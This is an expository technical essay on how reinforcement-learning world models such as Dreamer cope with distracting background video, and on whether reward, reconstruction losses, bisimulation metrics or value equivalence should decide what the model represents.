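# Visual distraction and whether reward must shape what a world model represents

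## World models, visual distraction and the claim under test

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Some agents first learn a world model, a network that predicts how the agent's situation will change after its actions, and then practise inside that model. When the agent sees through a camera, researchers commonly train the world model to reproduce each image. This works well in clean scenes, but when a video plays behind the task, the models often reproduce the video and leave out the object the agent has to control. Several research groups have concluded that reward must influence what a world model represents. Yet other experiments, some of them on the same family of agents, show world models shaped almost entirely by prediction and very little by reward.

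### One task, with and without a video

Cheetah Run, a task in the DeepMind Control Suite (a standard set of simulated physics problems), illustrates the basic terms. A flat, two-legged cheetah stands on a track. At each time step *t*, the agent receives an observation, here a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, and picks an action, a short list of numbers that drive the cheetah's joints. The simulator returns a reward between 0 and 1, which rises with forward speed. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

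The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A good policy earns a high return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for slightly less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount γ is just below 1. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy. Value can differ from immediate reward because a crouch that brings no reward now may set up a long stride.

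A model-free agent learns its policy or value estimates directly from the rewards it has collected. A model-based agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions, so it can practise on its predictions, which can reduce the experience it needs from the real environment. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced a model-based agent called Dreamer, which averaged 823 points over 20 visual control tasks after 5 million steps. The best model-free agent in the comparison averaged 786 points after 100 million steps.

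In *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) ran Cheetah Run in front of grayscale clips of people driving cars. The clips change neither the physics nor the reward, so they are a distractor, meaning observed content that does not help the agent choose good actions for the current task. The positions and speeds of the cheetah's limbs are task-relevant, because the agent needs them to predict future reward under different actions.

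Model-based agents are particularly vulnerable to visual distraction. Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024) point out in *Policy-shaped prediction* that in a model-free agent, the network that processes the image learns as part of the policy, so the task shapes it throughout. A world model has its own learning objective, which may have little to do with the task.

### Inside a Dreamer-style agent

Most of the experiments on distraction start from Dreamer or one of its successors. In these models, an encoder compresses each image into a latent state, a compact internal vector. This state combines a memory of earlier events with a stochastic part that adds information from the current image. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) describes the second version, DreamerV2, in which the stochastic part consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each.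 At five bits per variable, a new image can add at most 160 bits to the latent state, while a 64-by-64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers.

A dynamics network then predicts the next latent state from the current one and the chosen action, without access to the next image. A decoder turns the latent state back into a picture. A reward predictor reads the same latent state and estimates the reward. (Later versions add a small network that predicts whether the episode will continue.)

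The policy learns from imagined rollouts. Starting from a latent state from the agent's real experience, the dynamics network runs forward 15 steps while an actor network picks actions and the reward predictor scores the results. A critic network estimates the value of what follows those steps, and training adjusts the actor to raise the estimated return. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes this as background planning because the agent practises ahead of time. The agent then runs the improved policy in the real environment, adds the new experience to its dataset and repeats the cycle.

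The imagined rollouts don't use the decoder, which only provides a learning signal for the latent state. In DreamerV2, the world model stays fixed while the actor and critic learn, so if the latent state omits the cheetah's hind leg, policy training cannot restore it.

### The three loss terms

Training adjusts the encoder, dynamics network, decoder and reward predictor together to minimise one sum. Written as a loss, with *o* for the image, *r* for reward, *a* for action and *s* for latent state, it is

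$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \Big[ -\ln p(o_t \mid s_t) \;-\; \ln p(r_t \mid s_t) \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)\,\big\|\,p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big) \Big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss. In DreamerV2 the decoder outputs the centre of a Gaussian with unit variance, so apart from a constant, this term equals half the squared error summed over every pixel. *MuDreamer* (2024) states that, as a result, all information about the observation has to pass through the model's hidden state.

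The second term penalises errors in predicting reward. It is also a squared error, but it covers only one reward per step, compared with thousands of pixel values in the first term. *HarmonyDream* (2023) treats the two terms as separate tasks, observation modelling and reward modelling, and rescales their losses to a common size so that neither dominates.

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term measures how far apart two probability distributions over the latent state are. The encoder produces one using the image, and the dynamics network produces the other without it. Shrinking the gap improves the dynamics network's forecasts, but it also pushes the encoder towards latent states that are easy to forecast, which it could produce by recording almost nothing. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduces the third version, DreamerV3, which guards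 against this by giving the pressure on the encoder a tenth of the weight given to training the dynamics network, and by switching the KL penalty off whenever the gap falls below about 1.44 bits.

Of the three terms, only the KL term discourages the model from storing detail, and it does so by penalizing detail the model cannot predict. Storing random static therefore incurs a large penalty. Storing a driving video incurs a much smaller one because each frame resembles the last, even though the video is just as useless for controlling the cheetah.

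### The argument in premises

The case for involving reward runs as follows.

1. A world model has limited capacity. With its size, data and training time, it can encode and predict only so much.
2. A reconstruction loss charges for errors on every pixel, whether or not the pixel bears on the task.
3. In a scene full of irrelevant detail, that detail therefore crowds out task-relevant detail.
4. Reward identifies what is task-relevant.
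5. So reward must shape what the world model represents.

Few researchers would dispute the first two premises. The Atari game Video Pinball illustrates the second. It is one of the few Atari games on which DreamerV2 did worse than the model-free agents it was compared with. Hafner and colleagues suspect that the reconstruction loss did little to make the model represent the ball, which occupies a single pixel. Islam and Huber (2026), in *TaskSense*, add that standard benchmarks often hide the mismatch because their backgrounds are static and the objects that matter fill most of the frame.

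The third premise is empirical, and whether it holds depends on how much spare capacity the model has. Dreamer's score fell sharply when driving clips played in the background, but Fu and colleagues found that it rose again as they enlarged the model. Crowding out is therefore a matter of degree, and a large enough model might represent both the cheetah and the traffic.

Premise 4 is weaker than it looks, because a model could predict each reward perfectly and still lack what the policy needs. Fu and colleagues give the example of a simulated humanoid that earns reward for moving forward. The position of its centre of mass is enough to predict the reward, but choosing the next action may require the pose of the whole body. Predicting value would in principle cover more, since value includes expected future rewards, but value estimates are partly built from other value estimates and can make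 an unstable training signal. Rewards may also be rare, particularly early in training, when the agent seldom succeeds.

The argument also has a logical gap, because its conclusion follows only if nothing other than reward can identify what is relevant, and there are other candidates. One is inverse dynamics, or predicting the agent's action from the observations before and after it. The cheetah's legs help with that prediction, unlike the passing cars. Islam and Huber use this signal instead of reward to guide a filter that selects which parts of the image enter the encoder.

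### Prediction builds, something selects

Strong evidence supports the rival view that world models come from prediction losses and that reward contributes little. Hafner and colleagues found that training the original Dreamer's representation on reward prediction alone was not enough to solve the control tasks, and that image reconstruction did best on most of them. For DreamerV2, they blocked one training signal at a time across 55 Atari games and scored each agent as a fraction of the human world record, capped at 1. The full agent averaged 0.25. It averaged 0.24 without the reward gradient (the change to the network's weights that comes from errors in predicting reward or value) and 0.01 without the gradient from image reconstruction. In a similar comparison on 14 varied tasks, DreamerV3's performance also depended mainly on reconstruction.

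Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap built their next agent, Dreamer 4, around that finding (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). It learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, entirely from recorded play. One network learns to compress video frames by reconstructing them, without reward, and is then frozen. A second learns to predict how the compressed frames change. Reward enters only afterwards, through added task inputs. These receive information from the rest of the model but send none back, so the current task cannot directly alter the predictions. Errors in predicting reward do adjust the second network at that stage, alongside the continuing video-prediction loss, but the way each frame is compressed is already fixed.

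None of these comparisons placed an unrelated video behind the task. They also tested which training signal can build a world model, meaning teach it predictive structure, whereas the four premises concern which signal selects the parts of the world that structure covers. A reconstruction loss will train a model of traffic as readily as a model of a cheetah. A reward signal that carries too little information to train either might still be enough to favour one over the other. The two views are therefore compatible, provided that reward selects what the model covers and prediction builds it.

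A network's design can build in this division. *StarWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger et al., 2026) gives a Dreamer-style agent an attention mask that selects which regions of the image reach the dynamics model, while reconstruction determines what the model extracts from those regions. It blocks the reconstruction gradient from the mask, so the signal that trains the mask can change while reconstruction keeps the same role. By default, the mask learns from inverse dynamics and consistency over time. In a variant, it also learns from reward prediction.

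### Three strengths of the claim

"Reward must shape the world model" can mean at least three things, and people often cite evidence for one to support another.

The selection claim, which is the weakest, is that under distraction a model of realistic size needs something to favour task-relevant content over the rest. Evidence for it would include a plain reconstruction model that fails with a video in the background but recovers when the video is removed from the reconstruction target. Finding that ordinary reconstruction preserves the cheetah at the model sizes people use would count against it.

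The reward-selector claim adds that reward must determine what a world model represents. A method that handled a wide range of distractors without reward data would count against it. *CF-JEPA* (2026) attempts this. It learns from recordings without rewards or task labels, treats distractors as the part of the scene that the agent cannot control, and at test time plans towards an image of the desired outcome. The paper concedes that the approach suits stray background movement and would fail on things that interfere directly with the task, such as an object blocking the view of it. The goal image also specifies the task, as reward does in other methods, but it is used only after the representation has formed.

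An argument from two tasks that look the same supports the reward-selector claim. Suppose the cheetah earned reward for matching the speed of the car on the screen behind it. The images and physics would be unchanged, but the video would now be task-relevant. A selector that never receives information about the task has to treat both versions alike, so it either wastes capacity on the video in the original task or fails in the new one. Zhang and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in Reacher, where an arm has to touch a target that its actions never move. With a continuous video behind the arm, the default mask dropped the target and the agent scored 391. Adding reward prediction to the mask's training raised the score to 789. When the background frames came in random order, the default mask kept the target and did slightly better than the reward-trained one, 690 against 657. In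 these tests, reward helped only when the other training signals failed to preserve the target. The argument shows only that a selector needs some information about the task, which a demonstration or a stated goal might provide instead of reward.

The reward-gradient claim, the strongest of the three, is that errors in predicting reward or value must change the world model's own weights. The direct test is to train with a distracting video in the background, block those errors' gradients from reaching the world model, and change nothing else. The claim gains support if the latent state no longer represents the cheetah, and it fails if the cheetah is still represented, even if reward helps in some other way.

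Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, ran a version of this test without the video. They stopped task-reward gradients from reaching the world model and let the agent explore out of curiosity or a similar internal drive. On 25 control tasks that used joint readings as input, many of these agents matched agents trained on the task's reward. In Craftax, a survival game played from images, the best reached 51 percent of the reward-trained agents' performance. Reward gradients are clearly unnecessary in some settings without distractions, but they may still become necessary when something else competes for the model's capacity.

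### Four routes from reward to representation

Reward can shape what a world model represents in more than one way. The most familiar is the reward-prediction loss, the second term of the Dreamer objective, whose gradient flows back into the encoder. Designers can strengthen this loss, as *HarmonyDream* does, or discard reconstruction and train only on rewards and values. The latter approach aims at value equivalence, which means that the model gives the right value updates for chosen policies and value functions, even if it gets other things wrong.

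Reward can also set weights on the reconstruction loss. Hutson and colleagues multiply each pixel's squared error by a weight $W_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = \sum_i W_i\,(\hat{o}_i - o_i)^2$$

The weight on each pixel's reconstruction error reflects how strongly the policy's chosen action would change if that pixel changed, averaged over the object the pixel belongs to. The model still learns by reconstruction, but reward trains the policy and so determines which errors count most. The researchers add a small uniform weight so that the model keeps a rough picture of everything else. Early in training, the policy has learned almost nothing, so the weights derived from it are close to random.

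A third approach trains the encoder so that distances between latent states match a bisimulation metric, which counts two states as close when they give similar rewards and lead to similar states. Two frames that show the cheetah in the same pose but different traffic behind it should then get nearly the same latent state.

The last route is through the data. Reward trains the policy, the policy decides where the agent goes, and the world model learns from what the agent finds there. Once a cheetah has learned to run, most of the new data it collects shows running. In Keller and colleagues' work, internal drives affect the world model only by this route. But this route can do little about a background video of traffic, which appears in every frame whatever the cheetah does.

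The data route matters most when interpreting ablations, which remove one component to see what it contributed. Blocking the reward gradient closes the first route but leaves the data route open. The DreamerV2 agent whose reward gradient was blocked still averaged 0.24, but it was learning from games played by a policy that had been trained on reward.

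## Theory: how a reconstruction loss divides limited capacity

The case for involving reward depends heavily on its third premise, that irrelevant detail displaces information the task needs. Information theory can be used to predict when to expect this. For a simple kind of image, an exact formula gives the best way to allocate a limited number of bits to minimise squared error, and the formula does not depend on the task.

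### Counting the error terms

At each time step the reconstruction loss adds up 12,288 squared errors, one for each number in the image, while the reward loss has one. On simulated robot-arm tasks, *HarmonyDream* measured a reward loss about two orders of magnitude smaller than the image loss.

When a video plays in the background, most of the error terms come from its pixels. Fu and colleagues report that the video replaces 83 percent of the pixels in Cheetah, 77 percent in Hopper (a one-legged robot) and 63 percent in Walker (a two-legged one). In Cheetah, about 10,200 error terms come from the video and 2,100 from everything else.

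The number of background pixels cannot by itself explain the failure, because the clean version of Cheetah Run has just as many. Background pixels in the clean version vary little, so the decoder can store their usual values in its weights, and the latent state needs to carry almost no information about them. A pixel takes up capacity in the latent state only if it changes in ways the decoder cannot reproduce from its weights alone.

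### Reverse water-filling

Rate–distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression, gives the lowest error achievable with a given number of bits. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, start with a single number drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance σ². With *R* bits to describe it, the lowest possible expected squared error is

$$D(R) = \sigma^2\, 2^{-2R}$$

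Each bit used to encode a quantity cuts its error to a quarter, so the first bit removes 75 units of error from a quantity with variance 100 but only 0.75 from one with variance 1.

Now suppose that an image consists of several independent Gaussian components, where component *i* has variance σᵢ². The encoder has *R* bits in total. If it spends *Rᵢ* of them on component *i*, an error of *Dᵢ* remains there. The total error is smallest when

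$$D_i = \min(\lambda, \sigma_i^2), \qquad R_i = \max\!\Big(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\lambda}\Big), \qquad \sum_i R_i = R$$

Here λ is a common error level, set so that the bits add up to *R*. Each component with variance above λ gets just enough bits to bring its error down to λ. The other components get no bits, and the decoder outputs their average values. Information theorists call this reverse water-filling. It follows from the first formula, in which the benefit of a little extra capacity is proportional to the remaining error. If two components received bits but had different remaining errors, moving a little capacity to the one with the larger error would reduce the total error.

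Real pixels are correlated, so the rule applies to the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, which are the variances of patterns of pixels that change together. If *n* pixels, each with variance *v*, brighten and darken together, they form a single pattern with variance *nv*. A large region that changes as a whole can therefore have far more variance in its pattern than a small one, even if its individual pixels vary no more.

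### A background and an agent

Suppose a model has 3 bits to encode a background component with variance 100 and an agent component with variance 1. Using all 3 bits on the background leaves an error of 100/64, or about 1.56. That is still more than the agent's entire variance, so the agent gets no bits and the decoder always draws it in its average position.

The agent gets no bits until the background error has fallen to 1, which takes ½ log₂ 100, or about 3.32 bits. The two then share any extra capacity equally. With 5 bits in total, the background gets 4.16 and the agent 0.84.

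Multiplying a component's squared error by a weight *w* has the same effect on the allocation as multiplying its variance by *w*. With a weight of 400 on its error, the agent counts as a component with variance 400, so it gets 2 of the 3 bits and the background gets 1.

| Total bits | Weight on agent's error | Bits for background | Bits for agent | Background error | Agent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
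| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.56 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.16 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 400 | 1 | 2 | 25 | 0.06 |

The errors in the table are before weighting. In the two 3-bit rows, the weight raises the total error almost tenfold, from 2.56 to 25.06, but makes the agent's error 16 times smaller. Choosing between the two models by ordinary reconstruction error would therefore favor the one that cannot locate the agent.

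### What weighting can and cannot do

The weight of 400 changes which component the encoder keeps, but the encoder still learns about the agent by reconstructing it. Policy-shaped loss weights also scale a prediction error, so they work only when the model has a prediction target.

Strengthening the reward loss has a similar effect, within limits. If the reward equals the agent component, adding a reward error with weight *w* to the unweighted image error raises the agent's total weight to 1 + *w*. With 3 bits, reward weights of 1, 10 and 100 give the agent about 0.09, 0.70 and 1.50 bits. *HarmonyDream* tried the same three weights in DreamerV2 and found that raising the weight could make the agent learn considerably faster. Removing the image loss altogether gave worse results that varied widely between runs. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) still rebalances the image and reward losses in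 the same way.

The extra weight applies only to details that help predict the current reward, so those that matter only for choosing the next action, such as the simulated humanoid's full pose, keep their original weight of 1.

### More capacity and more predictable backgrounds

If the theory is right, distraction should harm a larger model less, as happened when Fu and colleagues widened Dreamer's layers. The size needed depends on the background. A background with 50 independent components of variance 100 would take up about 166 bits before any were used to represent the agent, which exceeds DreamerV2's limit of 160 bits per new image.

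The kind of background matters as well as the amount of variation. In random static, each pixel changes independently, so *n* pixels form *n* separate patterns with variance *v* each. One bit can remove no more than three quarters of a single pixel's variance. A bit used on a limb made of dozens of pixels that move together removes more error, so the encoder should represent the limb first. The same reasoning applies over time. Cover and Thomas apply reverse water-filling to the frequencies of a signal, and a slowly changing signal concentrates its variance in a few of them. A driving video has large patches of similar brightness that persist from frame to frame, so representing it takes few bits for the amount of error removed.

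Fu and colleagues trained Dreamer with white noise behind the task and with driving videos. With white noise, it averaged 755 points in Cheetah Run, 770 in Hopper Stand and 738 in Walker Run. With driving videos, the averages were 326, 184 and 520. Walker had the smallest share of its pixels replaced and lost the least, but Hopper lost more than Cheetah despite having less video in view, so the share of pixels replaced only roughly predicts the loss. Video has regularities in both space and time that white noise lacks, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

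They also varied the number of background videos. Dreamer did worse with a smaller set, and they suggest it may have been memorising the videos. A small set of repeated clips is easier to predict than a large one, so this result fits the idea that more capacity goes to predictable detail. Hutson and colleagues likewise found that unlearnable distractors did less harm than ones the model could predict perfectly.

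### Variance and usefulness in photographs

Prioritizing the most variable parts of an image does harm when less variable parts are more useful. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, found this in image classification. They sorted the patterns in TinyImagenet, a collection of small photographs, by how much pixel variance each explained. A classifier trained on the top patterns, which together explained 90 percent of the variance, reached 45 percent accuracy. One trained on the bottom patterns, which together explained only 20 percent, reached 55 percent accuracy.

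The background made a large difference. When images had no background, the patterns best for reconstruction also worked well for classification, even when the latent representation had only a fifth as many dimensions as the image. For TinyImagenet, whose images have backgrounds, the overlap between the patterns best for each task grew only in proportion to the number of dimensions, and it was complete only when the representation had as many dimensions as the image. Classification is a different task from control, but the result supports the premise that squared error is a poor measure of how useful a representation is in cluttered scenes.

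### Objective mismatch

A model can also predict well and control badly when there is no background. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in agents that receive positions and speeds instead of images. They call it objective mismatch and attribute it to the use of separate objectives for training and planning. The model is trained to make the observed next states as likely as possible. A planner then uses it to maximise reward, which played no part in that training.

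They trained 1,000 models of cartpole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, and 2,400 models of a simulated half-cheetah. For each model, they compared the likelihood it gave to held-out data with the reward a planner earned using it. On data from expert runs, higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward. On data covering the whole range of states, they found no clear trend.

Another experiment started with a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180, and searched for changes that would lower the reward without making the predictions worse. Changing only the last layer, about 1 percent of the model's parameters, reduced the reward to 98 while slightly improving the likelihood. This shows that a good average prediction score can hide an error that badly harms control. Because the search was designed to find such an error, the result doesn't show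 how often ordinary training produces one.

Their proposed remedy was also a weight, but on situations instead of pixels. Prediction errors counted for less the further a situation lay from an expert's path. This helped when data was scarce. But when they trained only on points very close to the expert's path, performance declined because the model predicted poorly once the planner strayed from it. The method also requires knowing a good path in advance. Weighting each situation by its immediate reward would remove that requirement, but Lambert and colleagues warn that it would concentrate the model's accuracy near the goal and neglect the steps that lead there.

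The survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that predictive accuracy is often a poor guide to the quality of an agent's actions. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes this mismatch as often acceptable in a single task but critical when the environment changes.

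### Choosing what to model with a fixed number of bits

If squared pixel error is the wrong measure, one response is to keep the rate–distortion framework and replace the measure. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, treat the environment itself as the thing to compress. They compare the true environment *M* with a simplified model *M̂* through Bellman updates, which calculate a situation's value as its immediate reward plus the expected value of what comes next. The distortion is the largest squared difference between the two updates:

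$$d(M, \hat{M}) = \sup_{\pi, V, s} \big( \mathcal{B}^{\pi}_{M} V(s) - \mathcal{B}^{\pi}_{\hat{M}} V(s) \big)^2$$

Here 𝓑 is the Bellman update, and the supremum (sup) is taken over a chosen set of policies π, a chosen set of value functions *V* and all states *s*. A distortion of zero means that the model is value-equivalent to the environment. With room for only *R* bits, the lowest achievable distortion is

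$$D(R) = \inf_{\hat{M}:\ I(M;\hat{M}) \le R} \mathbb{E}\big[d(M, \hat{M})\big]$$

The term *I*(*M*; *M̂*) is the amount of information the model carries about the environment, and the average reflects the agent's current beliefs about that environment. A driving video that affects neither the reward nor the cheetah adds nothing to this distortion, however much its pixels vary, provided the chosen value functions do not depend on it either. The best model then uses no bits to represent it.

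Arumugam and Van Roy illustrate the trade-off with *N* small problems, where each action applies to all of them at once. The *n*th problem gives a reward of at most 1/*n* per step. An agent that tries to learn everything spends time on problems that give almost no reward, so an agent with limited capacity should learn the first few and ignore the rest.

They also bound the regret, meaning the total reward an agent is expected to lose compared with the best policy. Over *K* episodes of *H* steps, it is at most

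$$\sqrt{\bar{\Gamma} K R} + 2KH\sqrt{D(R)}$$

where Γ̄ limits how much squared regret the agent pays for each unit of information it gains. More capacity increases the first term, because the agent has more to learn, and reduces the second, because the model is less wrong.

Reward shapes the model here by defining which errors count, which doesn't require a reward gradient. But the agent needs some idea of where the rewards lie before it can tell what to leave out, so the method recalculates the compression in every episode from the agent's current beliefs. The bound assumes that a finite Γ̄ exists. Arumugam and Van Roy leave open how to apply the method in high-dimensional settings, which would include camera images. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) uses the same kind of function to express limits on an agent's time and computation as limits on information.

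The *R* in this theory also differs from the *R* in reverse water-filling, which measures how much information a latent state holds about an image. Here, *R* measures the agent's information about how the environment works, which a neural network stores mainly in its weights. A video of traffic can take up capacity in both the latent state, which has to encode the current frame, and the weights, which have to capture how traffic looks and moves.

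### Where the idealisation breaks down

Reverse water-filling describes the best possible encoder for Gaussian data, which reaches the theoretical limit only by compressing long sequences together. Encoding each Gaussian number separately with one bit leaves at least 36 percent of the variance as error, while the limit is 25 percent. Neural networks learn by small adjustments to their weights, and nothing guarantees that they will divide their capacity optimally.

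Too little training can have the same effects as too little capacity. Balestriero and LeCun found that autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input, learn high-variance patterns long before low-variance ones. If training stops early, a network may reproduce the background and miss the agent even though it has the capacity for both. They also found networks with the same reconstruction error whose accuracy on a ten-class image task ranged from 50 percent to almost 90 percent, so reconstruction error alone is not enough to determine what a representation contains.

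The training data may also be a cause. Lambert and colleagues slowed learning in cartpole, a very simple system, by adding thousands of irrelevant transitions to the training set. In Fu and colleagues' main experiments, each run drew a video only about 1,000 times from a pool of 737, so the model kept encountering unfamiliar scenes.

The improvement with model size favours the capacity explanation but doesn't prove it, because a wider network may also learn more from the same number of updates. A cleaner test would be to train the small model for longer on the same data. If the cheetah then appeared in its reconstructions, that would show the model had enough capacity.

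## Theory: what can safely be ignored, and which signals identify it

A world model trained with a squared-error loss devotes capacity to a background video because the video varies, whether or not the agent needs it. To avoid this, a designer has to know which differences between observations the agent can ignore without losing reward, and which signals identify them. Reward is the obvious signal, but under some conditions the agent's actions also let the model distinguish the agent from the video before the agent has earned any reward.

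### Bisimulation

Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same immediate reward and lead to each group of bisimilar states with the same probability. Any sequence of actions therefore produces the same rewards, with the same probabilities, from both states. The definition doesn't involve pixels, so two states can look very different and still be bisimilar.

This relation is all or nothing, and the smallest difference in reward breaks it. A bisimulation metric instead measures how far two states are from being bisimilar. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, who use such a metric to train an encoder, take this definition from earlier work:

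$$d(s_i, s_j) = \max_a \Big[ (1-c)\,\big|R(s_i,a) - R(s_j,a)\big| + c\,W\big(P(\cdot \mid s_i,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s_j,a)\big) \Big]$$

*R* is the reward, *P* is the probability distribution over next states, and *c*, which is at least 0 and below 1, sets the weight on the future. *W* is the Wasserstein or "earth mover's" distance. If each distribution were a pile of earth, *W* would be the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, with *d* as the distance between places. Since *d* appears on both sides of the formula, it is calculated by starting with every distance at zero and applying the formula repeatedly until the numbers settle.

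To see what the metric discards, suppose a task has two states, A and B. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step in A and 0 in B. Both states are absorbing, meaning the agent can never leave them. A 1,000-frame video plays in the background of both, so the agent may see 2,000 different images.

Two images of A with different video frames have equal rewards, and the image that follows each one will also show A. Each round of the calculation therefore adds nothing to the distance between them, which stays at 0.

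An image of A and an image of B differ in reward by 1, so the first round gives a distance of 1 − *c*. The second round adds *c*(1 − *c*), bringing the distance to 1 − *c*². After *n* rounds the distance is 1 − *cⁿ*, which approaches 1 as *n* grows. The 2,000 images thus fall into two clusters a distance of 1 apart. An encoder needs one bit to tell the clusters apart, compared with about 11 bits to identify each image.

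If both rewards are set to zero, the first round gives 0 for every pair of images, and so does every later round. A and B merge, and all 2,000 images get the same latent state.

### The value bound and sparse rewards

Merging states is safe only if the agent can expect about the same return from each. The metric guarantees this. If *c* is at least as large as the discount γ, the optimal values *V*\* of two states satisfy

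$$|V^*(s_i) - V^*(s_j)| \le \frac{d(s_i, s_j)}{1-c}$$

In the example above, A has value 1/(1 − γ) and B has value 0. With *c* equal to γ, the bound equals the difference between these values.

A second bound covers an agent that groups nearby states together. If each group contains states within a distance ε, and the encoder's distances are wrong by at most *L*, the error in the optimal value is at most

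$$\frac{2\varepsilon + 2L}{(1-\gamma)(1-c)}$$

This bound becomes too loose to be useful even when the encoder's error is small. If γ and *c* are both 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, values range from 0 to 100 and distances from 0 to 1. For an encoder whose distances are off by 0.005, the bound allows a value error of 100, which is the whole range. Actual errors may be far smaller, but the theorem guarantees little about an encoder that matches the metric only roughly.

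The zero-reward example doesn't violate either bound. If no state ever gives a reward, all values are zero, so merging all the states loses no value. Merging becomes a problem when rewards exist but the agent hasn't found them yet. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021) point out in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* that the agent may then merge all states into one, which leaves it without a representation that can guide its search.

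They tested this on a simulated combination lock with ten possible actions at each step. A wrong action led to a dead end, and reward came only at the end of a correct sequence. An agent trained with a bisimulation metric failed to solve the lock within 500,000 episodes at any length they tried, from 5 to 40 steps. Their own method, which learns from actions, solved it at every length.

### Why immediate reward keeps too little

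An encoder trained only to predict the current reward captures just the first round of the metric's calculation. Two images of a running body can show its centre of mass moving forward at the same speed, with the rear leg bent and ready to push in one and already straight in the other. If the reward is forward speed, both images have the same reward, so the encoder can give them the same latent state.

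The difference shows up one step later. Suppose the same push from the rear leg leads to a reward of 0.8 from the first pose and 0.3 from the second. The second round of the calculation then puts the images at least 0.5*c*(1 − *c*) apart, and further rounds can add the effects on later strides. The joint angles are therefore task-relevant.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues make the same point in causal terms. A representation that matches the metric must include everything that influences reward, directly or through a chain of later states. They expect a representation learned for walking to work for running too, since both depend on forward speed and its causes. It wouldn't work for picking up objects, because objects don't affect the walking reward, so the encoder would have dropped them.

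### Value equivalence

Bisimulation concerns which states an agent can merge. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, consider which mistakes a model can make without harming planning. They choose a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, each of which assigns a number to every state. A model is value-equivalent to the environment if

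$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi,\ v \in \mathcal{V}$$

Here 𝒯 is the Bellman update in the real environment, and the version with a tilde is the same update in the model. Arumugam and Van Roy relax this condition when they measure a model's distortion.

The two ideas can differ on what to discard. We can see this by adding to the earlier example an absorbing state C that gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and two states X and Y that give none. Whatever action the agent takes, it moves from X to A or B with equal probability, and from Y to C. X and Y have the same value, because the values of A and B average to that of C. Bisimulation still separates X and Y, because C is 0.5 from both A and B, which puts X and Y 0.5*c* apart.

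A model that wrongly sends X to C would be value-equivalent for the true value function, since the average value of the next state is unchanged. But if 𝒱 also includes a function that equals 1 at C and 0 everywhere else, the model is no longer value-equivalent.

Grimm and colleagues prove that this happens in general. As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models qualify, until only a perfect model of the environment remains. For example, with 10 states, 4 actions and known rewards, a transition model has 360 free numbers. Requiring equivalence for 4 independent policies and 5 independent functions leaves at most 200 free, and requiring it for 10 independent functions leaves none. A model that is right for every function must also predict the video correctly, because some of those functions depend on which frame is showing.

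Value equivalence also differs from bisimulation in that it allows a model to omit the video but doesn't require it to. A model that predicts every frame perfectly is still value equivalent. An encoder whose distances match a bisimulation metric, however, must give two frames of the same task state the same latent state, so it can't keep the video.

A model with limited capacity can be good enough if it is allowed to omit things. But *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) observes that classical model learning ignores how the agent will use the model. Grimm and colleagues show that maximum-likelihood training, which fits the observed transitions as closely as possible, can fail to choose a value-equivalent model even when the set of available models contains one.

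This approach can also fail when rewards are missing. If every reward so far has been zero and the only value function in 𝒱 is zero everywhere, any transition model passes the test. A designer can avoid this by adding functions unrelated to reward, but then needs some other principle for choosing them.

### Exogenous block MDPs

To state exactly when a background is irrelevant, Efroni and colleagues introduced the exogenous block Markov decision process, or exogenous block MDP. The situation behind each image has two parts, an endogenous state *s* and an exogenous state ξ. They change separately, and the action *a* affects only the first:

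$$P(s', \xi' \mid s, \xi, a) = P(s' \mid s, a)\, P(\xi' \mid \xi)$$

In one illustration, an agent walks along a path beside a pond. Its position is the endogenous state, while the ducks, ripples and changing light are exogenous. The ducks may move in any pattern, as long as they neither respond to the agent nor get in its way.

The word "block" refers to a further assumption that no two situations can produce the same image, so one image is in principle enough to work out both *s* and ξ. Cheetah Run doesn't quite fit, because a single image shows the cheetah's pose but not its speed. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues deal with this by treating several stacked frames as one observation. A car that hid the cheetah's legs would break the assumption more seriously.

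The original definition allows the reward to depend on ξ. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter version in which reward depends only on *s* and the action. ξ is exogenous noise only in this stricter version, meaning that it affects neither the task state nor the reward, so the agent can discard it without loss.

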